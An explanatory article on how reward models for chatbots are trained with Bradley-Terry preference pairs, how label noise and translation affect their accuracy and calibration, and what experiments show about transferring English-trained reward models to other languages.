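# How well reward models transfer across languages and withstand label noise

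## What a reward model learns and what can change when it is used

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers usually build it from a language model and use it late in the making of a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a second language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, sample n answers from it and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model replaces human judges, who would be too slow and expensive to consult about every answer. It therefore mostly scores text that no human has rated, some of it in languages or styles missing from its training data.

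### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another language model. For example, the prompt might be "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Answer A reads "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day and reheat it until it steams." Answer B reads "No, freezing makes rice poisonous." The label records A as the preferred answer.

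Nobody has written down a score for A or B, only a choice between them. To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also lies behind chess ratings. It gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 82%. Training then adjusts the model to lower the average, over all pairs, of

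loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

For the rice pair, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 1.70. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong outcome (here 0.18), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin soon have little effect on training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and notes that adding a constant to every answer's score for a given prompt changes no preference probability. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability as 2.0 and 0.5. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so a 2.0 on an English prompt and a 2.0 on its Thai translation need not mean the same quality.

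*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states what must be true of annotators for this formula to hold. Every answer has one fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution across annotators. On that reading, the 18% for answer B is the share of annotators whose bias toward B outweighs the gap in quality, and it does not reflect carelessness.

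Sun and colleagues also point out that it is odd to use the formula on preference datasets, where an answer typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its score in isolation. By contrast, chess players meet many opponents, and in one public ranking of 130 chatbots, each took part in more than 26,000 matches on average. The method still works because the reward model learns a function from an embedding, a numerical representation of the text, to a score, so each comparison affects the scores of all answers with similar embeddings. How well the model transfers therefore depends on how similar the embeddings of new answers are to those of the answers it was trained on.

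### Classifier, generative and implicit reward models

A classifier reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with a small layer that turns the internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls this type "discriminative", while other work calls it "explicit".

Generative reward models keep the ability to write text. When prompted to judge, they typically produce a critique followed by a score or verdict. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got somewhat higher accuracy from generative models than from their best classifiers, though the two types started from different base models. The generative models used more than 100 times as much computation per judgement, because a classifier needs about as much computation as generating one token (a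 word or word fragment), while a written critique may run to hundreds of tokens.

An implicit reward model needs no separate scoring model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and a score for answer y to prompt x can then be computed from the trained policy as β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability the trained policy assigns to y given x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before training, and β is a fixed scaling number. If training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B, then with β = 1 their scores are 0.69 and −0.69.

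Classifier and implicit reward models can share a base model, training data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit models rely more on the particular tokens in an answer and tend to do worse than classifiers on paraphrased or translated answers. Translation replaces almost every token, so a result for one type of reward model is weak evidence about another.

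### Using a reward model in a language it has no labels for

Most preference data are in English. Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets, of which only two are multilingual, including their own. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks for judges and reward models, seven of them in English only. Volunteer data are more varied but still uneven. According to *mR3* (2025), a release of 140,000 votes from the public site Chatbot Arena covers 126 languages, but 52% of the votes are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese, which leaves about a quarter for the other 122 languages.

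Even widely spoken languages can have almost no preference labels. Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, but *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) notes that most existing multilingual preference datasets are translated from English. HelpSteer3-Preference does contain original Indonesian prompts, but its published percentages imply that they account for only about 170 of its 40,476 pairs. Few languages have a state willing to collect preference data, but French does. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French.

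The alternative is to pay people to label pairs in each language. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate about $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70, for annotations that took between ten seconds and five minutes. Careful work costs more. Annotators for Mikhailov and colleagues earned $25 an hour on average and spent 12 minutes on each comparison, writing reasons under five criteria, so each comparison cost about $5. At $1.30 a pair, a dataset of 40,000 pairs costs $52,000 for each language. Labels from a language model are far cheaper, at one to two cents a pair in the English-language pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues. But using a language model to label pairs in Yoruba assumes that its judgement is still reliable in Yoruba, which is in doubt.

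Reusing English labels is therefore appealing. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, zero-shot transfer, which trains a reward model on preference pairs in a source language and then applies it to a target language for which it saw no preference labels. The main alternative, translate-train, machine-translates the source pairs and trains a new reward model on the result. Zero-shot transfer needs one reward model for all targets, while translate-train normally needs one per target and carries translation errors into the training data. Both methods assume that the better of two English answers is still the better one in Spanish. Wu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, and for the rice question it surely is, but they acknowledge that it is less safe where the judgement depends on culture.

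Zero-shot transfer also needs a base model that can already handle the target language. A multilingual base model is trained on ordinary text in many languages before preference training begins. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that this earlier training brings texts from different languages into a shared representation space. Preference training in English would then mostly teach the model to turn those representations into scores, which would work for other languages too.

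This is a conjecture, and the sharing between languages can be quite incomplete. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, plotted the embeddings of a small reward model as it trained on English pairs. The embeddings of good and bad English answers moved apart, but those of good and bad Korean answers stayed mixed together.

### Pairwise accuracy and calibration error

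The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct. The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect accuracy, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

Calibration error does take the gap into account. LeVine and colleagues define a reward model's confidence in a pair as the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities, which is 82% for the rice pair. A well-calibrated model ranks about 80 of every 100 pairs correctly when its confidence in them is 80%. To compute the error, they sort the test pairs into ten bins by confidence and take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

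Suppose the 100 pairs above fall into two bins. The first has 60 pairs with an average confidence of 95%, and the model gets 51 of them (85%) right. The second has 40 pairs with an average confidence of 65%, and the model gets 26 of them (65%) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points, all from overconfidence in the first bin.

One of the two measures can change without the other. Halving every score a reward model gives leaves its accuracy the same, since no pair changes order, but lowers its confidence in the rice pair from 82% to 68%. This doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the answers, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to send the uncertain cases to a human.

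### Three meanings of noise

Researchers use "noise" to mean at least three problems a preference pair can have, and the rice example shows that these problems have little in common.

If the label in the training data is swapped so that B ("freezing makes rice poisonous") is the winner, training raises B's score and lowers A's. With A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the swap increases the loss on this pair from 0.20 to 1.70. The strength of the push on the scores is proportional to 0.82 instead of 0.18, so one wrong label on an easy pair pushes more than four times as hard as the correct label would. The share of pairs with swapped labels is the flip rate, and raising it changes the reward model itself.

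If the label is swapped in the test data instead of the training data, the reward model is unchanged and still puts A above B, but the test counts this as an error. If a tenth of the labels in a test point to the wrong answer, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly scores 90%. Translation can also make a label wrong without anyone changing it. If the translator garbles the advice about reheating, A may no longer be the better answer, and the original label would then be wrong in the new language. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used human reviewers to filter badly translated prompts out of their multilingual benchmark, *M-REWARDBENCH*, for this kind of reason.

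In the third case, the text changes but both labels stay correct. The prompt becomes "can u freeze cookd rice??" and answer A becomes "ya cool it quick n freeze same day, reheat til its steamin". A is still the better answer, but a reward model trained on tidy prose may score it lower because the spelling has moved its embedding away from anything in the training data. This is much more like a change of language than a wrong label.

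Wu and Choudhury's "clean-to-noisy" experiment uses the third meaning. They used a language model to rewrite Reddit posts in formal English, then trained on the rewritten posts and tested on the originals, with the preference labels unchanged. Their result is evidence about slang and misspelling, but it doesn't show how a high flip rate affects a reward model.

Whether a label is "wrong" is less clear-cut than the rice pair suggests. Two of the researchers in the study by Banerjee and colleagues independently labelled 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, and agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Wu and colleagues cite agreement between humans of 63% to 67% on comparable tasks. Agreement is much higher in HelpSteer3-Preference, partly because Wang and colleagues filtered the judgements. They collected three to five per pair, kept the three closest to one another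 and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. For the pairs such a filter removes, it is often unclear whether a label is an error or a minority opinion.

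## What theory predicts about wrong labels and changed data

### Training labels flipped at random

The simplest model of wrong training labels is a process that swaps the winner and loser of every preference pair with the same probability p, whatever the pair is about. Let P be the true probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The data then show A as the winner in two cases. Either the judge preferred A and the label stayed as it was, with probability (1 − p)P, or the judge preferred B and the process swapped the label, with probability p(1 − P). Adding the two gives

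recorded P = (1 − p)P + p(1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p)P

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives recorded P − 0.5 = (1 − 2p)(P − 0.5). When p is below 0.5, 1 − 2p is positive, so the answer most judges prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. When p is 0.5 the labels are random, and above 0.5 they favour the worse answer.

Wrong labels shrink a reward model's confidence even when they are too rare to change which answer it prefers. Suppose the probability that a correct label favors answer A over answer B is 0.9, and 30% of labels are flipped at random. The probability that a recorded label favors A is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. A reward model that fits this data perfectly scores A 0.66 points above B, while clean data would give a gap of 2.2. At this flip rate no recorded preference can exceed 70%, so a developer who sends every pair with confidence under 75% to a human would send all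 of them. Best-of-n sampling suffers less because it uses only the order of the answers.

Random flips also raise the number of labels needed. With n labels on pairs like this one, chance moves the observed share of wins by roughly 0.5/√n. Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the expected share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2p. To detect the preference as clearly as before, the chance variation must shrink by the same factor, which takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

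| Flip rate | A 90% preference becomes | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Clean labels that 40,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times | 25,600 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times | 14,400 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times | 6,400 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times | 1,600 |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times | 400 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a guarantee of this form for direct preference optimization. They assume that the developer knows the flip rate, that the policy is log-linear (its log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the text) and that the training answers cover those features well. They also replace the usual loss with

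corrected loss = [(1 − p) × loss for the recorded label − p × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2p)

For the rice pair at p = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.92 with the right label and 2.83 with the wrong one, and over many flips these average to the clean value of 0.20. The same correction applies to training ordinary reward models. The usual loss has no such guarantee, because flips change the log-odds of every preference, and more data does not remove that bias. In one experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO against a policy trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped.

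The formula assumes that errors are random. Under that assumption, 25 labels from a language model that is wrong 40% of the time are as informative as one perfect human label, and they cost at most 50 cents instead of about $1.30. But the errors of a language model with weak Yoruba are not random. It misreads the same idioms every time, so a larger dataset repeats the mistake.

### Flips that depend on the pair

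In the mildest kind of pair-dependent error, annotators pick the worse answer more often when the two answers are closer in true quality. Sun and colleagues assume this kind of error, and that annotators are never wrong more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Annotators who follow it produce many wrong labels even without extra flipping, if the right label is the one that favors the answer with the higher true value. In an example by Sun and colleagues, two answers come from the same language model and their quality is normally distributed. When the spread of quality matches the annotators' inconsistency, only 67.5% of labels are right. Making the spread (or the annotators' sensitivity) about three times as large raises this to 84.3%.

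An experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, gave a result close to the lower figure. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human preferences. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons and labelled every pair twice, first by always choosing the answer with the higher score (noiseless) and then by drawing the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability (noisy). The two labels differed for 33.6% of the pairs.

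Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on near-ties, where choosing the worse answer matters little. It therefore doesn't require the roughly nine times as many labels that a uniform flip rate of 33.6% would. The noise also carries information, since two answers that split judges evenly should have similar scores.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and used them for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the largest gain in true score at any n. Without label noise, this peak gain grew in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With noisy labels, which they tried only at these two sizes, it explained 95% and 96%, although log M fitted the smaller model's results just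 as well. Their theory predicts the same form of growth with and without noise, with a constant that depends on the amount of noise.

These fits compare the shape of the curves and leave their height free, so they don't measure how much the noise reduced the gain. But the curve is so flat that even a large loss of labels makes little difference. Cutting 300,000 comparisons to a ninth, for example, lowers √log M by only 9%.

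Label errors do more harm when they occur regardless of how much two responses differ in quality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded labels and found that small shifts in them barely affected accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, while replacing half of them with arbitrary labels lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%.

A reward model with sizeable errors in its scores can still choose well when judges clearly prefer the best answer. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study how much clear preferences help. They measure regret, the true reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest estimated score. If they assume nothing about how clear the preferences are, their upper bound on regret shrinks with the cube root of the squared error in the scores, so a thousandfold reduction in squared error lowers the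 bound tenfold. If judges clearly prefer the best answer on almost every prompt, the bound shrinks nearly in proportion to the squared error, so the same reduction lowers it almost a thousandfold.

They also ran a simulation with two possible answers per prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. They made between 10% and 80% of the training pairs ambiguous by replacing the true preference probability with a random value between 40% and 60%, then tested on clean data. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs. Labels for these pairs are wrong half the time on average, so ambiguous shares of 10% to 80% correspond to flip rates of 5% to 40%.

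When annotators mislabel a particular pair more than half the time, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident, the labels favor the worse answer. If the better answer should be preferred with probability P = 0.9 and the flip probability for that pair is 0.7, the recorded P is 0.34, and more labels only reinforce the wrong ranking. An average flip rate can hide this problem. If annotators reverse 90% of the labels on a tenth of the pairs and no others, the overall flip rate is only 9%, yet the reward model learns the wrong order for a tenth of the pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a flip probability for each pair and can reverse the direction of training when that probability exceeds 0.5. A correction that uses one rate for the whole dataset cannot reverse individual pairs.

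Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make the same point about training in general. They split the expected loss on each example into a clean part and an erroneous part, weighted by the chance that the example's label is wrong, so the erroneous part dominates when that chance is high. They then ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets. The share of labels it flagged as possibly wrong ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 47.8% in SHP, which is built from Reddit votes. These shares are a poor guide to p because the labels are on single answers, so an answer that won one comparison and lost another may look mislabelled.

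In the worst case, an attacker can flip a fixed number of labels and picks the most damaging ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives guarantees against such attacks, but only for log-linear models.

### When no set of scores fits the labels

Even uniform label flips can reverse the ranking of two answers that were never compared directly. For example, judges of four answers to one prompt might prefer W to Z 98% of the time, X to Y 85% of the time and Y to Z 85% of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores then put W 3.89 above Z and X 3.47 above Z, so W ranks first. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded preferences fall to 69.2%, 64% and 64%. The scores fitted to these put W 0.81 above Z and X 1.15 above Z, so X ranks first, even though the preferred answer in each of the three comparisons is unchanged.

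This happens because flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones, while Bradley-Terry score gaps have to add up along a chain of comparisons. The order changes only if W and X start out fairly close. But when most answers are compared only once, a reward model has to infer most of its rankings indirectly.

If annotators had also compared W with X, no set of scores would have matched all the recorded preferences exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, given enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the recorded ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 0.028 on average when the data followed a Bradley-Terry model and by 0.066 when they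 did not. The scores approached the true ones in both cases, but only because the researchers had designed the mismatch to leave the closest model unchanged, which random flips are not guaranteed to do. A mismatch can also arise without any wrong labels, for example when developers create the winning answer by editing the losing one.

### Wrong labels in the test data

Let a be a reward model's true accuracy and ε the share of test labels that point to the wrong answer. The reward model agrees with the label when both are right, with probability (1 − ε)a, or when both are wrong, with probability ε(1 − a), provided that their errors are unrelated. So

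measured accuracy = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

A perfect reward model scores 1 − ε, and every difference between reward models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε.

Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of the label error rate ε, which cannot be observed directly. Suppose two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, err independently and are each wrong equally often. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.63, which gives ε = 0.245. If each test label comes from one such annotator, a perfect reward model scores about 75% and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 70%. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators would cut the label error rate to about 15% and raise the perfect model's score to about 85%.

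Agreement of 63% is low but not unusual among reported figures. *DMoERM* (2024) gives a general range of 60% to 75%, which corresponds to ceilings of 72% to 85%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions, which correspond to ceilings of 86% and 84%.

These ceilings depend on how the errors are spread across pairs. Suppose the annotators never err on 26% of the pairs and guess at random on the other 74%. They still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.37), but a perfect reward model also scores 63%. If annotators err independently and do no worse than chance on any pair, 63% agreement allows any ceiling between 63% and 75%. Since errors cluster on close calls, the true ceiling is probably below the standard figure.

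Shared biases have the opposite effect. If both annotators favour long answers, they will agree on some wrong labels, which makes the labels look more accurate than they are. A reward model trained on judgements from similar people may learn the same bias, agree with the wrong test labels and score above the supposed ceiling. That score would be a poor measure of the model's accuracy in the sense of a.

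A reward model can appear to transfer poorly between languages if the test labels are worse in one language than in the other. Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time in both English and Thai. If 10% of the English test labels are wrong, it scores 82% in English. If bad translation raises the share of wrong labels to 20% in Thai, it scores 74% there, and the eight-point gap comes entirely from the test labels.

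### A bound for new languages and messy text

When the text changes and the labels stay correct, neither formula applies. The relevant theory comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet data unlike their training data, and it treats a new language and bad spelling alike. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + 2 × K × ¼ × W

"Error" here is the average of σ(r(loser) − r(winner)), the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong outcome. For the rice pair it is 0.18, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. K is the most the score can change per unit of distance between two texts. The ¼ is the steepest slope of σ, and the 2 appears because each pair has two answers. W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target. If each prompt with its answer is a point in space, W is the smallest average distance the source points must move to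 coincide with the target points. W is small if English and Thai versions of the same answer lie close together.

Like zero-shot transfer, the bound assumes that the same preferences hold in both domains. It has no term for translation errors that garble the preferred answer or for cultural differences that make people prefer the rejected one. The proof also holds one answer fixed, averages over the other, and treats this average as the same function in both domains. This is correct only if the second answers come from the same distribution in both, but when the language changes, the language of those answers changes too. Measuring the distance between whole preference pairs would fix this step, but it would require knowing which answers are preferred in the target language, and those labels are missing.

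Wu and Choudhury use the bound to motivate DIAL, a training method that pulls source and target embeddings together, but they give no values for K or W. Realistic values would probably make the bound useless for predicting the target error. K depends on the steepest change in score anywhere, and it can be large because one word can reverse the meaning of an answer. If adding "not" moves a text by 0.1 and changes its score by 1.5, K is at least 15. With a distance of 0.1 between source and target, the bound then allows the target error to exceed the source error by 0.75, which covers almost every possible outcome.

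The result gives an even weaker guarantee when converted into pairwise accuracy. Each misranked pair has an error of at least 0.5, so the share of misranked pairs is at most twice the average error. A target error of 0.25 therefore guarantees only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss. A large W allows a large loss but doesn't predict one, since a reward model might ignore everything that distinguishes English from Thai. A small W is reassuring only if good answers in one language lie near good answers in the other. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that embeddings can align through a shortcut. In their example, the source task is to pick the one vegetable among fruits, and the target task is to pick the one fruit among vegetables. A reward model could make the two sets of embeddings overlap and still learn to pick "not fruit", which is wrong on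 every target example.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a quantity that researchers can compute, called connectivity. It is high if any two scoring functions that disagree about the test answers would also disagree on the training comparisons, and low if two such functions could agree on nearly all the training pairs. In their theory, accuracy depends on connectivity and on the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the answers being compared.

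They tested this by training four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different English dataset. Each model was a linear scoring layer on fixed embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. All four then scored the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Another reward model had labeled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

| Training data | Labels flagged by Pan and colleagues | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
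|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 47.8% | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |

PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF emphasise safety, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to poor coverage of general instructions. SHP has the best coverage, but its margins are smaller than UltraFeedback's. The share of labels that Cleanlab flagged explains much less. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, 10,000 of its pairs would carry about as much information as 20 clean ones, but SHP gave better results than PKU-SafeRLHF, where Cleanlab flagged almost nothing. In this comparison, the match between training and test data mattered more than how clean the labels appeared. Four datasets in one language are too few to support forecasts for Thai or Yoruba based on connectivity.

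## Controlled experiments that change only the language

This bound is too loose to replace measurement. The simplest way to measure the effect of a new language is to machine-translate English preference pairs, keep their labels, and see how a reward model's accuracy changes. Researchers don't flip labels on purpose in these experiments, but bad translations can make some labels wrong in the training or test data, which may account for some of the results below.

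### Translating the prompt, the answers or both

In an early experiment, LeVine and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on English summaries. Each test prompt was a text, and the two answers were summaries of it. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
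|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The three languages gave similar results. With everything translated, accuracy ranged from 63.5% in German to 65.3% in Spanish. The model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Translating the answers lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompt. Part of the reason is that the two answers share a prompt. A French prompt that lowers both scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged, while translating the answers can change each score by a different amount. A judge of summaries can also often choose correctly without the prompt, by preferring the clearer or fuller summary. LeVine and colleagues found signs of this when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random.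 Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. The language of the prompt probably matters more for a maths problem, because nobody can tell which of two numbers is right without reading the question.

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 87% for English pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. So with translated answers, the model was almost as confident as in English but wrong more often. A developer who sends low-confidence pairs to a human would get little warning of the extra errors. Random word changes also reduced accuracy faster than confidence while the changes were few, and translation resembled changing about 15% of the words.

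Wrong test labels could account for some of the loss, since translation may have reversed which summary was better in some pairs. If this were the only cause, translation would have to have reversed about 15% of the pairs to lower accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. That seems too many for translation from English into French, Spanish and German, but a smaller share is quite plausible, especially where the two summaries were already close in quality.

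### What the base model had read

DeBERTa-v3-large, the base model in this experiment, was pre-trained on English text, so it doesn't fit the conjecture of LeVine and colleagues that multilingual pre-training makes such transfer possible. *DeBERTaV3* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, lists its training data as Wikipedia, books, news, stories and web pages, the same data used for the earlier model RoBERTa. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes these as "five English-language corpora" with over 160 gigabytes of text. The multilingual version of DeBERTaV3 is a separate model with its own training data.

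A weaker form of the conjecture may still be right. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that common English corpora contain a good deal of text in other languages. Even when this text makes up less than 1% of a large dataset, it can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. If 0.1% of DeBERTa's 160 gigabytes of training text was in other languages, that would be roughly 25 million words.

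Blevins and Zettlemoyer also found that models perform better in a language when their training data contains more of it. An English base model should therefore do much worse in Thai than in French. The summary experiment can't confirm this, because all three of its languages are common on the web and share an alphabet and many words with English. Names and numbers also stay the same in French translation, and the summary that gets them right is often the better one.

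### Training in English or in the target language

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model for another language is better trained on English data or on a translation of that data. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Another reward model had produced more than half of the labels. They trained a classifier reward model on each of the five language versions, starting from two multilingual base models with three billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For the test, they translated RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

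Zero-shot transfer from English beat translate-train by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points in all eight comparisons. The table shows the English-trained model's lead, with the Llama result first and the Qwen result second. The last column is the average of chat, hard chat and safety.

| Target language | All four categories | Reasoning | Other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 / +2.6 | +6.9 / +5.4 | +3.5 / +1.8 |
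| Italian | +6.0 / +3.2 | +9.4 / +3.2 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
| Korean | +4.3 / +4.3 | +12.9 / +12.2 | +1.4 / +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 / +2.8 | +26.7 / +16.9 | −2.8 / −1.8 |

The reasoning category, which consists of maths and code, accounts for most of the lead in Korean and more than all of it in Chinese. The Llama model trained on Chinese got only 52.6% of the Chinese reasoning pairs right, barely better than guessing. But it got 86.6% right on the original English pairs, though it had seen no English labels. It had clearly learned something that helps with maths and code but couldn't apply it to the Chinese version of the test. Translation may have damaged the solutions, or Llama may follow an argument better when the words around the symbols are English.

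The reasoning score may also depend on formatting. Wang and colleagues note that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred solutions put the result in a typeset box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed results would score well on these pairs without checking the mathematics. English training data keep such formatting intact, but translation may alter it.

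On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models scored 54.7% and 58.7%, 14 and 11 points below the Chinese-trained ones. The Korean-trained models did about as well as the Chinese-trained ones, with 68.4% and 70.1%, so training in Chinese was not necessary. The Spanish- and Italian-trained models also beat the English-trained ones. Training on machine-translated text in any language seems to have helped with a machine-translated test.

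### Is English the best source?

Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward modelling, but their full results, which include a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, support a weaker claim. The table shows each reward model's accuracy averaged over the Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese tests.

| Training language | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.0% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
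| Spanish | 72.1% | 73.2% | 77.0% |
| Italian | 71.6% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Korean | 69.2% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Chinese | 68.7% | 73.4% | 73.5% |

English is the best source language for both small models, while Spanish is slightly better for the larger model. When trained in English, the larger model scores 1.1 points higher in Chinese, 0.9 higher in Italian and 0.6 higher in Korean than when trained in the target language, but 0.9 lower in Spanish. Differences this small could be due to chance on a test of 3,000 pairs.

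Matching the training language to the test language made surprisingly little difference. Excluding English, each of the three base models was trained on four translated training sets and tested on four translated tests. The matching training set came first in two of the twelve comparisons, both in Spanish. By chance, it would come first in three on average.

The training sets must differ in some other way, and translation quality is the obvious candidate. The English pairs are originals and the rest are machine translations, so in this experiment translation quality always changes with the language. Korean and Chinese differ more from English than Spanish and Italian do, so their translations may well contain more errors, including garbled answers whose training labels are now wrong. The base models were probably also trained on more Spanish than Korean, which would produce the same ranking.

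Hong and colleagues report no control that separates the effect of translation from the effect of the language itself. One such control would be to translate the English pairs into Korean and back into English, then train a model on the result. If that model did as badly as the Korean-trained one, the damage would come from translation, and if it did as well as the one trained on the original English, the damage would come from the language.

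English isn't clearly the best training language in experiments on reasoning alone, either. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. When judging solutions from a maths model based on Llama 3.1 8B, models trained on several languages beat those trained only on English by 1.2 points and those trained only on the target language by 1.5. English-only training was therefore only 0.3 points better than target-only training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which studied policies rather than reward models, found that English was often not the best source language.

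Even where English is the best source language, transfer is far from complete. The English-trained Llama model scored 90.0% on the original RewardBench, 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese. Increasing Qwen's size from three to seven billion parameters raised accuracy by 3.1 points in English but by an average of only 0.5 points in the other four languages.

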